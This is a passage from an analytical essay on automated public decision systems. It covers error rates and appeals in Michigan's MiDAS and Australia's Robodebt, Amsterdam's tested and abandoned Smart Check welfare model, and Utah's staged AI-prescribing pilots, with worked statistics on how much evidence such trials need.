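MiDAS is best known for an error rate of 93 percent, which comes from the state's first review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases. The computer had decided all of these cases alone, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results, which cover fraud findings that people had not appealed.

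| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review: computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review: computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review: computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better system-wide figure for decisions made by computer alone is 85 percent, because it covers many more cases. It measures wrong findings of fraud, not wrong findings of overpayment. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Wrongly finding fraud in those cases was still a very serious error, given the size of the penalty.

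The last row of the table gives a reason for caution about relying on human review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for reversals in an earlier batch of cases that had some staff involvement. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter, a flaw that Michigan shared with Robodebt and that staff involvement had not removed. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned about $460 in every week, including those when she reported no wages.

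The fall from 85 to 44 percent doesn't show how much the investigators helped, because the cases they received may have been different. The 44 percent also isn't a fair baseline for human decisions, since the computer had selected the cases.

### What a test would have needed

As far as the public record shows, neither government measured its system's error rate before launch. Michigan published its error rate, 93 percent, more than a year after it stopped making automatic findings. A much smaller check could have exposed the problem at the start. If 85 percent of findings are wrong, a random sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within about 3.5 percentage points of the true rate. Amsterdam later tested a welfare model before deciding whether to adopt it, and abandoned it.

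The test would also have needed the right standard. Australian officials needed to compare Robodebt's bills with what people had earned in each fortnight, which meant collecting payslips for the sample. If they had just repeated its averaging by hand, they would have found almost no mistakes. Michigan needed to check for evidence of intent as well as for an overpayment.

Money collected was a particularly bad measure of success. *Technology and Public Law* reports that MiDAS brought in over $60 million in four years. Every wrongful penalty paid increased that total, so wrongly accusing more people could make the system look more successful.

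Software faults also matter, even if the rule is sound. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records show a major fault in importing data into MiDAS, so the agency often accused people without the information it needed. A test using complete files would have missed this fault, so the agency would have needed to test the whole process on files as they arrived.

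### Who had to prove the debt

Robodebt's fifth step was probably the most harmful. The department treated a missing or inadequate answer as proof of a debt, which shifted the burden of proof from the government to the citizen.

Suppose the department writes to 1,000 people, of whom 200 were overpaid, and that half of the overpaid and half of the rest fail to send enough evidence. The department confirms 100 real debts from the replies. It also records a debt for each of the 500 people who did not send enough evidence, although 400 of them owe nothing. Two-thirds of its 600 debts are therefore false. More accurate software would send fewer letters to people who owe nothing, but anyone it flagged by mistake would still have to disprove the debt.

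People can fail to reply adequately for many reasons. The fruit picker may have moved, or the farm may have closed. In 2016 Australia removed the effective six-year limit on court action to recover benefit debts, so a demand could concern work he did long ago. *Technology and Public Law* describes people waiting on hold for eight hours when they called about their debts.

An agency that accuses someone of owing money should first have evidence about the fortnights in question. It is often better placed than a former employee to demand records from an employer, and even Michigan's agency had trouble getting employers to supply weekly wages. Governments can reasonably ask citizens for evidence in some circumstances, such as when a person claims a tax deduction and usually has the receipt and knows what the expense was for.

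When the agency reviewed cases based on quarterly averaging, it reversed the fraud finding unless an employer supplied those weekly figures. Some people who had worked while claiming may therefore have escaped a penalty. The reversal rate is thus an imperfect measure of how many people were innocent, but a good measure of how often the state could not support its accusation. A case the agency had counted as fraud in 2014 could count as unproven in 2017 without any new evidence, because the agency now had to prove its case.

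### Appeals that left the system running

People in both places had a right of appeal, and many who used it won. In Australia, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in many cases. Each ruling could correct one person's debt, but the department went on billing others in the same way. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, in May 2018 one department sent the other a ruling that the law did not authorise averaging for youth allowance. The second department sought outside legal advice, and the scheme ran for another 18 months.

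The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues and alert senior staff to them. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions on benefits. Without publication, a claimant may not know that others have already won the same argument.

Michigan's state auditor found that in 2014 the unemployment agency had not given many people adequate notice of its accusations, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld.

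Stronger cases may be more likely to be appealed, but this is unlikely to explain much of that figure for the computer's own decisions, because the state's later review reversed 85 percent of those that nobody had appealed. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, compared with 62,784 in which people did not appeal. If the agency had treated every unappealed decision as correct, it would have thought the system was right more than nine times in ten.

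Contestability therefore requires more than a right to have one's own case corrected. The Royal Commission recommended that the department generally refrain from recovering a debt while someone is disputing it. This would have protected only people who appealed. A further safeguard would be to suspend the whole system when reversals on appeal exceed a limit set in advance. Someone outside the agency should have the power to do this, because both agencies had a financial reason to keep their systems running.

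Outside scrutiny can also fail if it depends on what the agency discloses. The Royal Commission found that the Department of Social Services had been involved in deception to obtain a report on Robodebt from the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. An auditor of an automated system therefore needs direct access to the system's rules and case files.

### What money could and could not repair

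Australia first settled a class action over Robodebt for A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission later made thousands of documents public, and victims used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. The government agreed to a new settlement before a court ruled on that claim. On June 23, 2026, Beach approved up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for compensation.

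Many victims can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, while others can seek more by documenting their losses. The final payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had hoped for. In September 2026 parliament passed a law to facilitate the settlement (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The measures exempt the payments from tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

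Beach writes that many deaths connected to a Robodebt have been documented. The settlement can compensate people close to those who died if they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. Financial decisions like these can have irreversible consequences, so the amount of money at stake in each case is a poor guide to how much testing a system needs.

*Technology and Public Law* reports that 1,100 people in Michigan filed for bankruptcy after false accusations. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017, but refunds could not restore the homes and jobs people had lost. That year, in the federal case Zynda v. Zimmer, the agency agreed to stop using MiDAS's automated functions without human review. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency that people could sue state agencies for damages for violating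 their constitutional rights. The state then settled that class action for $20 million. By 2024 the victims had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's public policy programme STPP (2024).

Michigan could take decisions away from the software more easily than it could replace the software. The state stopped automatic fraud findings in 2015 but kept extending the supplier's contract. In 2021 it was not well placed to change suppliers before that contract expired, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021).

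### Australia's unfinished reforms

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations, and publication of the rules and algorithms so experts can examine them. It also suggested a body with the power to audit these systems. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. It was still developing the framework in July 2026 (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

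Parliament has passed a narrower rule. From December 10, 2026, organisations covered by the privacy law must include key details of their automated decision-making in their privacy policies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). The fruit picker could then learn from the department's policy that a computer might be involved, but the rule would not require the department to check his earnings before sending a bill.

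A bill from the independent MP Kate Chaney, which Parliament has not passed, would go much further. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill's measures, including risk assessments, explanations to those affected, a public register of systems and audits by the Ombudsman. The register and audits would probably add more protection than the bill's ban on unlawful automation, because Robodebt was already unlawful.

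Senate committees also examine bills that would let automated systems make decisions, and they consider whether those decisions call for discretion, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). That check would not have caught Robodebt, because the government introduced averaging without asking parliament to change the law.

### Whether the lessons apply to capable AI

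Defenders of AI can reply that these systems were crude sets of rules and that a modern model would not make such obvious mistakes. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, partly agrees. In *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, published in The Point, he writes that even an early version of ChatGPT could identify the flaw in Robodebt. He blames the people who chose the scheme, but notes that automated data-matching made it possible.

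The reply is right about this particular error. A capable model could detect that the fruit picker's income was seasonal, request his payslips and read them in whatever form he sent. It might also distinguish honest mistakes from fraud much better than a rule that treats every discrepancy as fraud. The 93 percent figure therefore doesn't indicate how often a current model would be wrong.

Government lawyers identified Robodebt's legal flaw without AI before the scheme began, and officials proceeded anyway. They could have ignored a model's warning just as easily, or instructed the model to use averaged income. Even a highly intelligent model could not work out how much someone earned in a particular fortnight from an annual total alone. It would need access to the missing records and permission to leave a case unresolved until it had them.

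A government also chooses who bears the burden of proof and what effect an appeal has, and these choices matter even if the software is very accurate. A system that billed 433,000 people with an error rate of only 2 percent would still bill 8,660 of them wrongly. If they had to disprove their debts from old payslips, many would probably pay money they did not owe.

Some of a capable model's errors could be harder to correct than Robodebt's. Averaging was a single method that anyone could reproduce with a calculator, so lawyers could challenge hundreds of thousands of debts together. A model might misread a payslip in one case and misinterpret an employer's letter in another. No single ruling would expose all those mistakes, and victims would have trouble showing that the errors had a common cause. An agency using such a model would need to keep checking random samples of its decisions against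 original records, including decisions that nobody had appealed.

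## Amsterdam's tested and abandoned welfare model

Amsterdam ran the kind of test that Australia and Michigan had skipped. From 2019 the city developed a model, Smart Check, to select social assistance applications for investigation. The city compared the model's mistakes with those of its caseworkers, tried to correct a bias it found, and dropped the model after a disappointing live pilot in 2023. Much of the public evidence comes from an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, which appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

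The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### The task and the model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the first screening, so that investigators could look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city aimed less to catch fraudsters than to keep people from running up debts by being overpaid, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance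 Fairer* (2025).

Smart Check was a decision-support tool. *Researchworthiness*, the city's official Algorithm Register entry for the model, describes a procedure in which one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third decided on the benefit. The choice of whom to investigate still needs its own test, because an appeal can restore a wrongly refused benefit but can't undo a home visit.

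The model used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a score by adding up each input's contribution, so staff can see why an application scored highly. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

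The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. This created a selective labels problem, because the city knew the outcomes only for people it had chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### The recipients' objection

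The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, advised the city to stop it. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) recounts that the city had asked the council for its views on the model's design and use.

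Its members objected to treating age as a sign of risk, and the team removed that variable. Their other objections, as Openresearch.amsterdam reports them, were harder to resolve by changing the model. They thought it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and they objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 percent. At that rate, about 970 of every 1,000 people the city scored would be honest, however accurate the model was.

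The city could answer that caseworkers already read every application, and that better screening would spare some honest people an investigation. This is a good answer to the complaint about proportionality, but the recipients also disagreed with the city about what needed fixing. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, and other advocates were more concerned about problems that even a model that made no mistakes would not have fixed: benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for documents, and officials who distrusted recipients.

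Elected politicians had little chance to settle the disagreement. The city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### Tests before and during the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were wrong. The city also measured how often its caseworkers wrongly flagged people from different groups, as a human baseline.

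The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared groups by the share of all their members who were wrongly flagged. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of Dutch ones. Dutch applicants did worse by another standard, because 39.6 percent of the flags they received were wrong, compared with 33.3 percent for non-Dutch applicants. Bail scores involve the same conflict between standards.

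| Stage | Groups wrongly flagged more often | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals | The baseline |
| First model | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch nationals (by about 30%) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often) | More biased than caseworkers overall |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Little difference between Western and non-Western nationals | 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests |
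| Live pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals | No better than caseworkers, according to the journalists |

The team tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 deserved investigation, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 did. The team can count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both groups appear to contain 50 people who deserved investigation, and adjust the remaining people in the opposite direction. A model trained on the reweighted data is less likely to rely on an input that mainly separates the two groups.

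Reweighting improved the measure the city was targeting. But Lighthouse Reports found that it had widened the gap between parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not examined. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that its model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

In the pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 new applications over several months. The journalists reported that the city investigated more people than before, and that each investigation was about as likely as before to find something. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also reversed.

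The city's own account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Comparing the model directly with caseworkers might have resolved the conflict. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city should have had caseworkers screen at least a random sample of the pilot applications without seeing the model's result.

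### Why the correction didn't last

Some of the poor performance probably came from training the model on a very different mix of cases. Suppose a model flags 60 percent of the applications that deserve investigation and 30 percent of those that don't.

| | 1,000 training cases | 1,000 new applications |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve investigation | 500 | 70 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 42 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 279 |
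| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 13% |

The model distinguishes the two kinds of application equally well in both columns, but in the second it flags far more people for needless investigations. The city could have reduced these by raising the 0.56 threshold, but it would then have missed more errors.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting changes how a model uses its inputs, and whether the result is fair depends on how common those inputs are in each group. Suppose a corrected model wrongly flags 30 percent of honest people who have claimed benefits before and 10 percent of honest people who haven't. If half of the honest people in each group have claimed before, the model wrongly flags 20 percent of both groups. If 70 percent of the honest Dutch people among new applicants have claimed before, the same model wrongly flags 24 percent of them and still 20 percent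 of the other group, so it is now biased against Dutch applicants. Nobody has shown that this shift happened in Amsterdam.

The pilot was also small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of the 800 women and 80 of the 800 men. Women would be wrongly flagged about 22 percent more often, but a model that treated men and women identically would produce a gap at least that large by chance about 15 percent of the time. If wrong flags were three times as common, the same relative gap would be strong evidence of bias. The journalists could therefore be right about the gap they measured even if the city was right that it didn't know whether the gap would last.

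### What made it possible to stop

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. When the team began testing for bias, it knew the city would cancel the project if the bias could not be corrected. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot did not meet the condition of preventing unintended discrimination "with certainty". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but accepted that the city could not definitely say the model did not discriminate.

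Setting the condition beforehand meant the team had to show that the model met it, and could not treat an inconclusive result as permission to continue. But the city's account gives no numerical limit, and no sample can provide certainty. A more useful condition would have stated the largest acceptable gap between groups and how many cases the city needed to measure it. If about one in ten people receive a wrong flag, measuring the gap between two groups of equal size to within one percentage point takes roughly 15,000 applications. At the pilot's pace, collecting that many would have taken two to four years.

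Caseworkers could not have met a standard of certainty either, but their figures made the tests more useful. With them, the city could tell whether a correction made applicants better or worse off than they already were under caseworkers.

The city could also withdraw the delegation fairly easily. The pilot was short, the city had developed the model mostly in house, and it still had caseworkers who could do the screening. It estimated its spending at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, much less than the €2.4 million a year it had hoped to save. Few people would have lost anything by the decision except the team that had worked on the model for years. Many other governments have stopped only when forced to. The cases in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) include a Dutch fraud-detection system called SyRI and an Idaho system that set care budgets for disabled people. Courts found both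 unlawful.

### Whether the city should have tried

The process arguably worked, because the city tested the model on a limited number of people, found that it fell short and stopped before it could do much harm. Deloitte and the city's privacy reviewers had approved the model, and the reweighted version had passed the city's tests on past applications. Only the live pilot revealed that the correction did not hold for new applicants. The case is therefore good evidence for running live trials rather than approving a model based on reviews and old data alone.

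Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks the model should never have got that far. He warned before the pilot that equalising results for migrants as a whole could leave a bias against migrant women, or only those in certain neighbourhoods. Testing every such combination quickly becomes impractical because the groups become so small. Five characteristics with two values each divide 1,600 applicants into 32 groups of 50 on average, and if one in ten applicants is wrongly flagged, each group contains about five wrong flags. De Zwart also doubts that a government may legitimately use data about past behaviour to predict what its citizens will do.

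Amnesty International goes further and wants a legal ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms. It has called on public bodies to stop using them now (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

But caseworkers have hidden biases too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that abandoning the model meant returning to a process that was also biased. Van der Vliet didn't dispute this, and said the recipients had always considered the existing system discriminatory. The recipients' position is consistent, but it calls for reforming the caseworkers' screening as well as rejecting the model.

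Amsterdam could also have compared the model with random checks, which give honest people in every group the same chance of being investigated. If 70 of 1,000 applications contain serious errors, 100 random checks will find about seven. A model that finds only slightly more in 100 checks is probably not worth the risk of bias, but one that finds 40 would be much harder to reject for unfairness alone. The comparison wouldn't answer the recipients' question about whether the city should put its effort into finding errors at all.

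Better safeguards may not persuade benefit recipients to accept AI either. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

### After Smart Check

The city council agreed in April 2024 to end the project, and caseworkers resumed the screening. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

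The city abolished the Participation Council soon after it abandoned the model. The mayor and aldermen proposed this in December 2023, and the city council withdrew the ordinance that had established the Participation Council, according to the city government (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Its former members can't join the newer Advisory Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The timing is not evidence that the city abolished the Participation Council because its members opposed Smart Check, but the city lost a group of people who knew the project well.

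Amsterdam still uses algorithms to help with other decisions. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local audit office written the month before the pilot ended, the mayor and aldermen called a ban undesirable and unnecessary. They promised to require their own approval for high-risk algorithms and to discuss with the city council how to exclude bias as far as possible. Since July 2025, the city has used software to select requests that qualify for tax relief, with an employee making the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*.

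De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to social assistance but haven't applied. Even an algorithm meant to help people can carry risks. The national benefits office uses one to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and offers them help. The Netherlands Court of Audit warned in 2025 that what parents disclosed could be used against them, because staff who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. The office still uses the algorithm and has not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

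Privacy law barred Amsterdam from sharing applicants' individual records, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. To test the city's model, the journalists instead sent their code to the city, which ran it on the real data and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city to report the results honestly, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier figures. The arrangement still allowed much more scrutiny than usual. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

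Comparable tests from other governments are rare, and the closest examples examine systems already in use. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examined the algorithm the Dutch student-grant agency had used to select students for checks, but only after years of use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) used five years of real decisions to audit a deployed public employment system, and notes that few such systems have been independently evaluated. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group that de Zwart once led, used freedom-of-information requests to ask ten Dutch municipalities for their impact assessments and bias analyses.

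Even when an agency has measured bias, the public may not hear about it for months. An internal analysis at the Dutch benefits agency UWV found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had the findings from December 2025, but they did not become public until October 2026, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*.

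## AI prescribing in Utah

Utah lets AI systems prescribe medicine in stages. Doctors approve every prescription at first and check fewer as the system's record grows. Amsterdam, by contrast, gave its model a single pilot and set no numerical limit for passing it. Utah's systems provide a private medical service and do not decide anything on the state's behalf. But because state law reserves prescribing for licensed people, the state must decide how much evidence it needs before an AI may prescribe without a doctor. A court would face a similar choice if it wanted to let an AI issue rulings instead of only drafting them.

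The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend a rule for one company for up to 12 months and extend the arrangement twice. The agency that regulates the profession has to agree.

### Renewing an existing prescription

The first prescribing pilot was with Doctronic, which signed its agreement in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new drug or change a dose.

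Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has no refills left. The process runs as follows:

1. She proves her identity and photographs the label or the bottle.
2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a prescription database.
3. It asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent blood tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

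The system must send a case to a doctor if it is complex, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug is doing harm. The woman can also ask for a doctor at any point. Her pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The pilot started with 191 drugs, including birth control, blood thinners, and treatments for diabetes, high cholesterol and depression. It excludes controlled substances. The state later removed butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

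Under the original agreement, a doctor had to approve renewals for the first 250 patients before they reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every renewal after it had gone to the pharmacy, and after that they would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The state has since changed the first stage so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions and only with the office's approval. This is an improvement, because 250 patients spread over 191 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. However, a group can still include drugs with very different risks. The agreement's drug list put flecainide in the same class as atorvastatin, a common cholesterol drug.

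### A first prescription for acne

In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which an AI writes first prescriptions. This is a bigger step because no doctor has already chosen the drug and the system has to assess the patient's condition. It selects from preapproved treatments using photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It may prescribe only creams and other topical drugs, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The service starts at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

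The system must block the prescription or hand the case to a doctor for certain patients, including those who are pregnant, breastfeeding or under 18 and those with severe acne.

Published descriptions of the stages differ:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology's account | The state's general rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. | Two independent doctors approve every prescription. |
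| 2 | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. | Doctors review decisions weekly, after at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases. |
| 3 | A doctor reviews a sample each week. | Doctors review at least 10% each month. |

The difference matters most at the end of the first stage, because one hundred patients can't easily supply the "hundreds of cases" that the state's rules require before doctors stop approving each prescription.

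### Who answers for a mistake

A licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription in both pilots. The companies must insure themselves against malpractice claims or set aside the means to pay them, and patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic has also agreed to cover claims against the two state bodies that signed its agreement.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the named doctors are responsible for what the tool does and that their licensing standards are unchanged. But in Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division promises not to take action against a doctor who relies on the AI, never deals with the patient and is involved only as the named prescriber. Once doctors stop approving each renewal, the woman's lisinopril could therefore be prescribed in the name of a doctor who never saw her file, and the division wouldn't discipline the doctor for that. Engin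 and colleagues want an accountable person to take part in serious decisions, and they would probably not consider this doctor accountable.

A lawsuit might hold the company behind an AI responsible for problems with a prescription, as the doctor who signs one normally is. Whether the company has that responsibility is unclear because nobody has yet asked the courts to decide, the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello explains in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might also be a medical device that needs federal review, and Utah can waive only its own rules.

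Doctronic must report each month how many requests its AI accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. In the acne pilot, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription. The state can end either pilot at any time and for any reason. This makes the delegation easy to withdraw, at least while the pilots are small and ordinary clinics still handle most prescriptions.

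### Five months of renewals

The published results cover only Doctronic's first stage, in which doctors still approved everything. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives percentages for the first five months and describes the sample as small. Scaled to 1,000 requests, they come to roughly this:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
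| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First or second doctor found renewal appropriate | 698 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor agreed that renewal was not appropriate | 193 |
| Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, and agreement rose to 97 percent after second opinions. Under the acne pilot's 95 percent standard, Doctronic would fail on the first figure and pass on the second. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because cases went to another doctor when the first one wanted more information, so a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. A fairer check would also send a random sample of the agreed cases to a second doctor. The state should specify which figure counts before it sees the results.

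The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. A human baseline like this is hard to find for Nevada's appeals tool. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information its AI had collected. If the AI never asked about the woman's dizziness, the reviewer might approve her lisinopril without learning of it. Michigan's investigators had a similar problem when they relied on the same averaged wages as the computer. Utah has started an independent evaluation of the Doctronic data.

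By spring 2026, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in the cases where doctors disagreed with the AI. Since a doctor approved every renewal, this safety record covers the AI and the doctor together and is weaker evidence about the AI alone.

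Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases and found that their treatment plans matched 99.2 percent of the time. Medical Economics (2026) reports that state officials say this result helped them decide to proceed. But the leading diagnosis matched only 81 percent of the time, so either different diagnoses often led to the same treatment or the study counted matches generously. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for months.

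### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the acne system treats its first 100 patients without a mistake. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

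| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | First stage of the acne pilot |
| 250 | 1.2% | First stage for one group of Doctronic's drugs |
| 500 | 0.6% | Second stage of the acne pilot |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | First two stages of Doctronic's original agreement |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |

A system that makes a mistake in 1 in 100 cases would have a 37 percent chance of a perfect first stage in the acne pilot, but less than a 1 percent chance of completing 500 cases without a mistake. One error in those 500 would raise the upper limit on the error rate from 0.6 to about 0.95 percent.

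Whether 0.6 percent is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a mistake usually means irritated skin from a cream, 500 cases are probably plenty. They are far too few for blood thinners, because a wrong renewal could cause fatal bleeding and a wrong refusal could cause a stroke. The state uses a fixed count of 250 prescriptions for every group of medicines, which doesn't follow its principle of demanding more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

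Hard stops need a separate calculation. Suppose 5 of the first 100 acne patients are pregnant and the system stops all 5 prescriptions. Only those 5 cases test the pregnancy stop, so the system could still miss as many as 45 percent of pregnant patients. Waiting for enough real cases would be slow and dangerous. Testers can instead invent several hundred pregnant patients who mention the pregnancy in different ways, or only when asked, and check whether the system stops the prescription each time.

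The 95 percent agreement standard is also less demanding than it sounds. If doctors disagree with 5 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be about 10 percent.

Showing that an AI is better than doctors takes more cases. To tell error rates p₁ and p₂ apart, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of finding one when none exists. If the AI errs in 3 percent of cases and doctors err in 5 percent, n is about 1,500 cases for each. Doctronic's agreement provides for a comparison with doctors' usual decisions, but it doesn't require anyone to check a set of ordinary renewals for mistakes in the same way.

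### What the numbers assume

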